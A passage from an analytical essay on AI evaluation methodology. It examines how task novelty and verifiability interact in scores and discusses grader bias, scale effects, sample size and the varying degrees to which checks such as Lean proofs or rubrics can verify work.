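| **Familiar** | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| **New** | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| **Cost of novelty** | 30 points | 50 points | |

If the two costs simply added up, the system would lose 30 points for novelty and 10 for the lack of a verifier, and would score 50% on tasks that are new and judged. It scores 30%. The missing 20 points are an interaction, which means that the effect of one property depends on the other:

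$$(90-60)-(80-30)=-20$$

A plausible explanation is that practice and checking can partly substitute for each other. On familiar work, the system has usually learned what a good answer looks like, so removing the verifier reduces its performance only slightly. On new work with a verifier, it can make many attempts and keep those that pass. On new work that nobody can check, it has neither form of help.

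The evaluator can test this explanation by repeating the new verifiable tasks with the checker hidden from the system and used only to grade final answers. If the score falls from 60% to 35%, the system was relying on search during the test. If it stays near 60%, the system probably learned a skill in training that works without feedback, and the low score on judged tasks needs another explanation.

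#### Results that imitate an interaction

Grader bias alone could produce the missing 20 points. Suppose the system succeeds on 50% of the new judged tasks, as the simple sum predicts, but graders reject 40% of the good answers because they are unusual. The recorded score would be $0.5\times 0.6$, or 30%. The reviewers in a shadow evaluation could make this error if they favoured their own approach. Giving graders some good but unconventional human answers would show how often they reject such answers.

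Random grading errors instead make the interaction look smaller than it is, provided they are equally common on familiar and new tasks. If graders err 10% of the time in each direction, a recorded 80% corresponds to a true 87.5%, and a recorded 30% to a true 25%. The true drop from familiar to new judged tasks would then be 62.5 points, not 50. Such errors therefore cannot explain the interaction, but errors that are more common on new tasks could.

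Unequal difficulty is harder to rule out. If people succeed on 75% of the tasks in three of the cells but only 55% in the fourth, a similar drop in an AI system's score may only mean that the fourth cell's tasks are harder. The evaluator can choose tasks so that people score equally in every cell, but judges must then grade people's work on the hard-to-verify tasks too. If the judges are biased against unusual answers, the new tasks could look harder than they are. The evaluator might then replace them with easier ones, which would hide part of the effect being measured.

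The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In odds, the familiar verifiable score is 9 to 1 and the new one is 1.5 to 1, so novelty divides the odds by 6. On judged tasks it divides them by about 9.3. The interaction is still present in odds, but it looks less dramatic than a drop of 30 points compared with one of 50. In other data, changing the scale could make the interaction vanish or reverse, especially when one score is close to 100%.

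Finally, the test needs many tasks. With 50 independent tasks in each cell, the margin of error on the 20-point effect is about 23 points, so chance could account for all of it. With 200 in each cell, the margin is about 12 points, but expert graders would need a long time to mark the 400 answers that require judgment. Both margins assume that every task is a separate kind of problem.

### Verifiability as a matter of degree

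The obvious objection to the grid is that few tasks are simply verifiable or not, and that better tools keep moving the boundary. For example, the proof that settled the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. Experts could check the proof long before a program could. Once someone adds the missing result to the library, the next proof that needs it will be far easier to check by program.

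Adamczewski and Bloom also describe weaker checks. One older benchmark of open problems accepts a formula if it matches a known number to high precision, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Another used a separate checking program for each problem, and two problems were removed in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Rubrics are also making judged work more verifiable, as Replica shows, though with many more errors than Lean.

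The objection is right about the labels, but an evaluator can instead report each check's price, delay and rate of wrong acceptances on a particular date. The evaluator can then use the earlier formula to estimate how much search the check can support. A proof checker that never errs and a language-model judge that wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred belong at different points on a scale, and evaluators can still test the prediction that search helps more toward the proof checker's end.

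Keeping the tasks fixed would avoid much of the argument about where the boundary lies. An evaluator could take research problems like those of First Proof, translate the ones that Lean can express into Lean, and give half the systems access to Lean's checker. Referees would grade all the final arguments, written in ordinary language. Because both groups would face the same problems, any difference between them would come from the checker, not the difficulty of the mathematics.

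Better tools will still leave some judgements to people. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the proof contains a new idea. A task that becomes verifiable also may not stay new for long, because developers can train on whatever the new checker grades. An evaluator who repeats a two-by-two test a year later therefore has to reassess how new and how verifiable each task is, even if the tasks have not changed.
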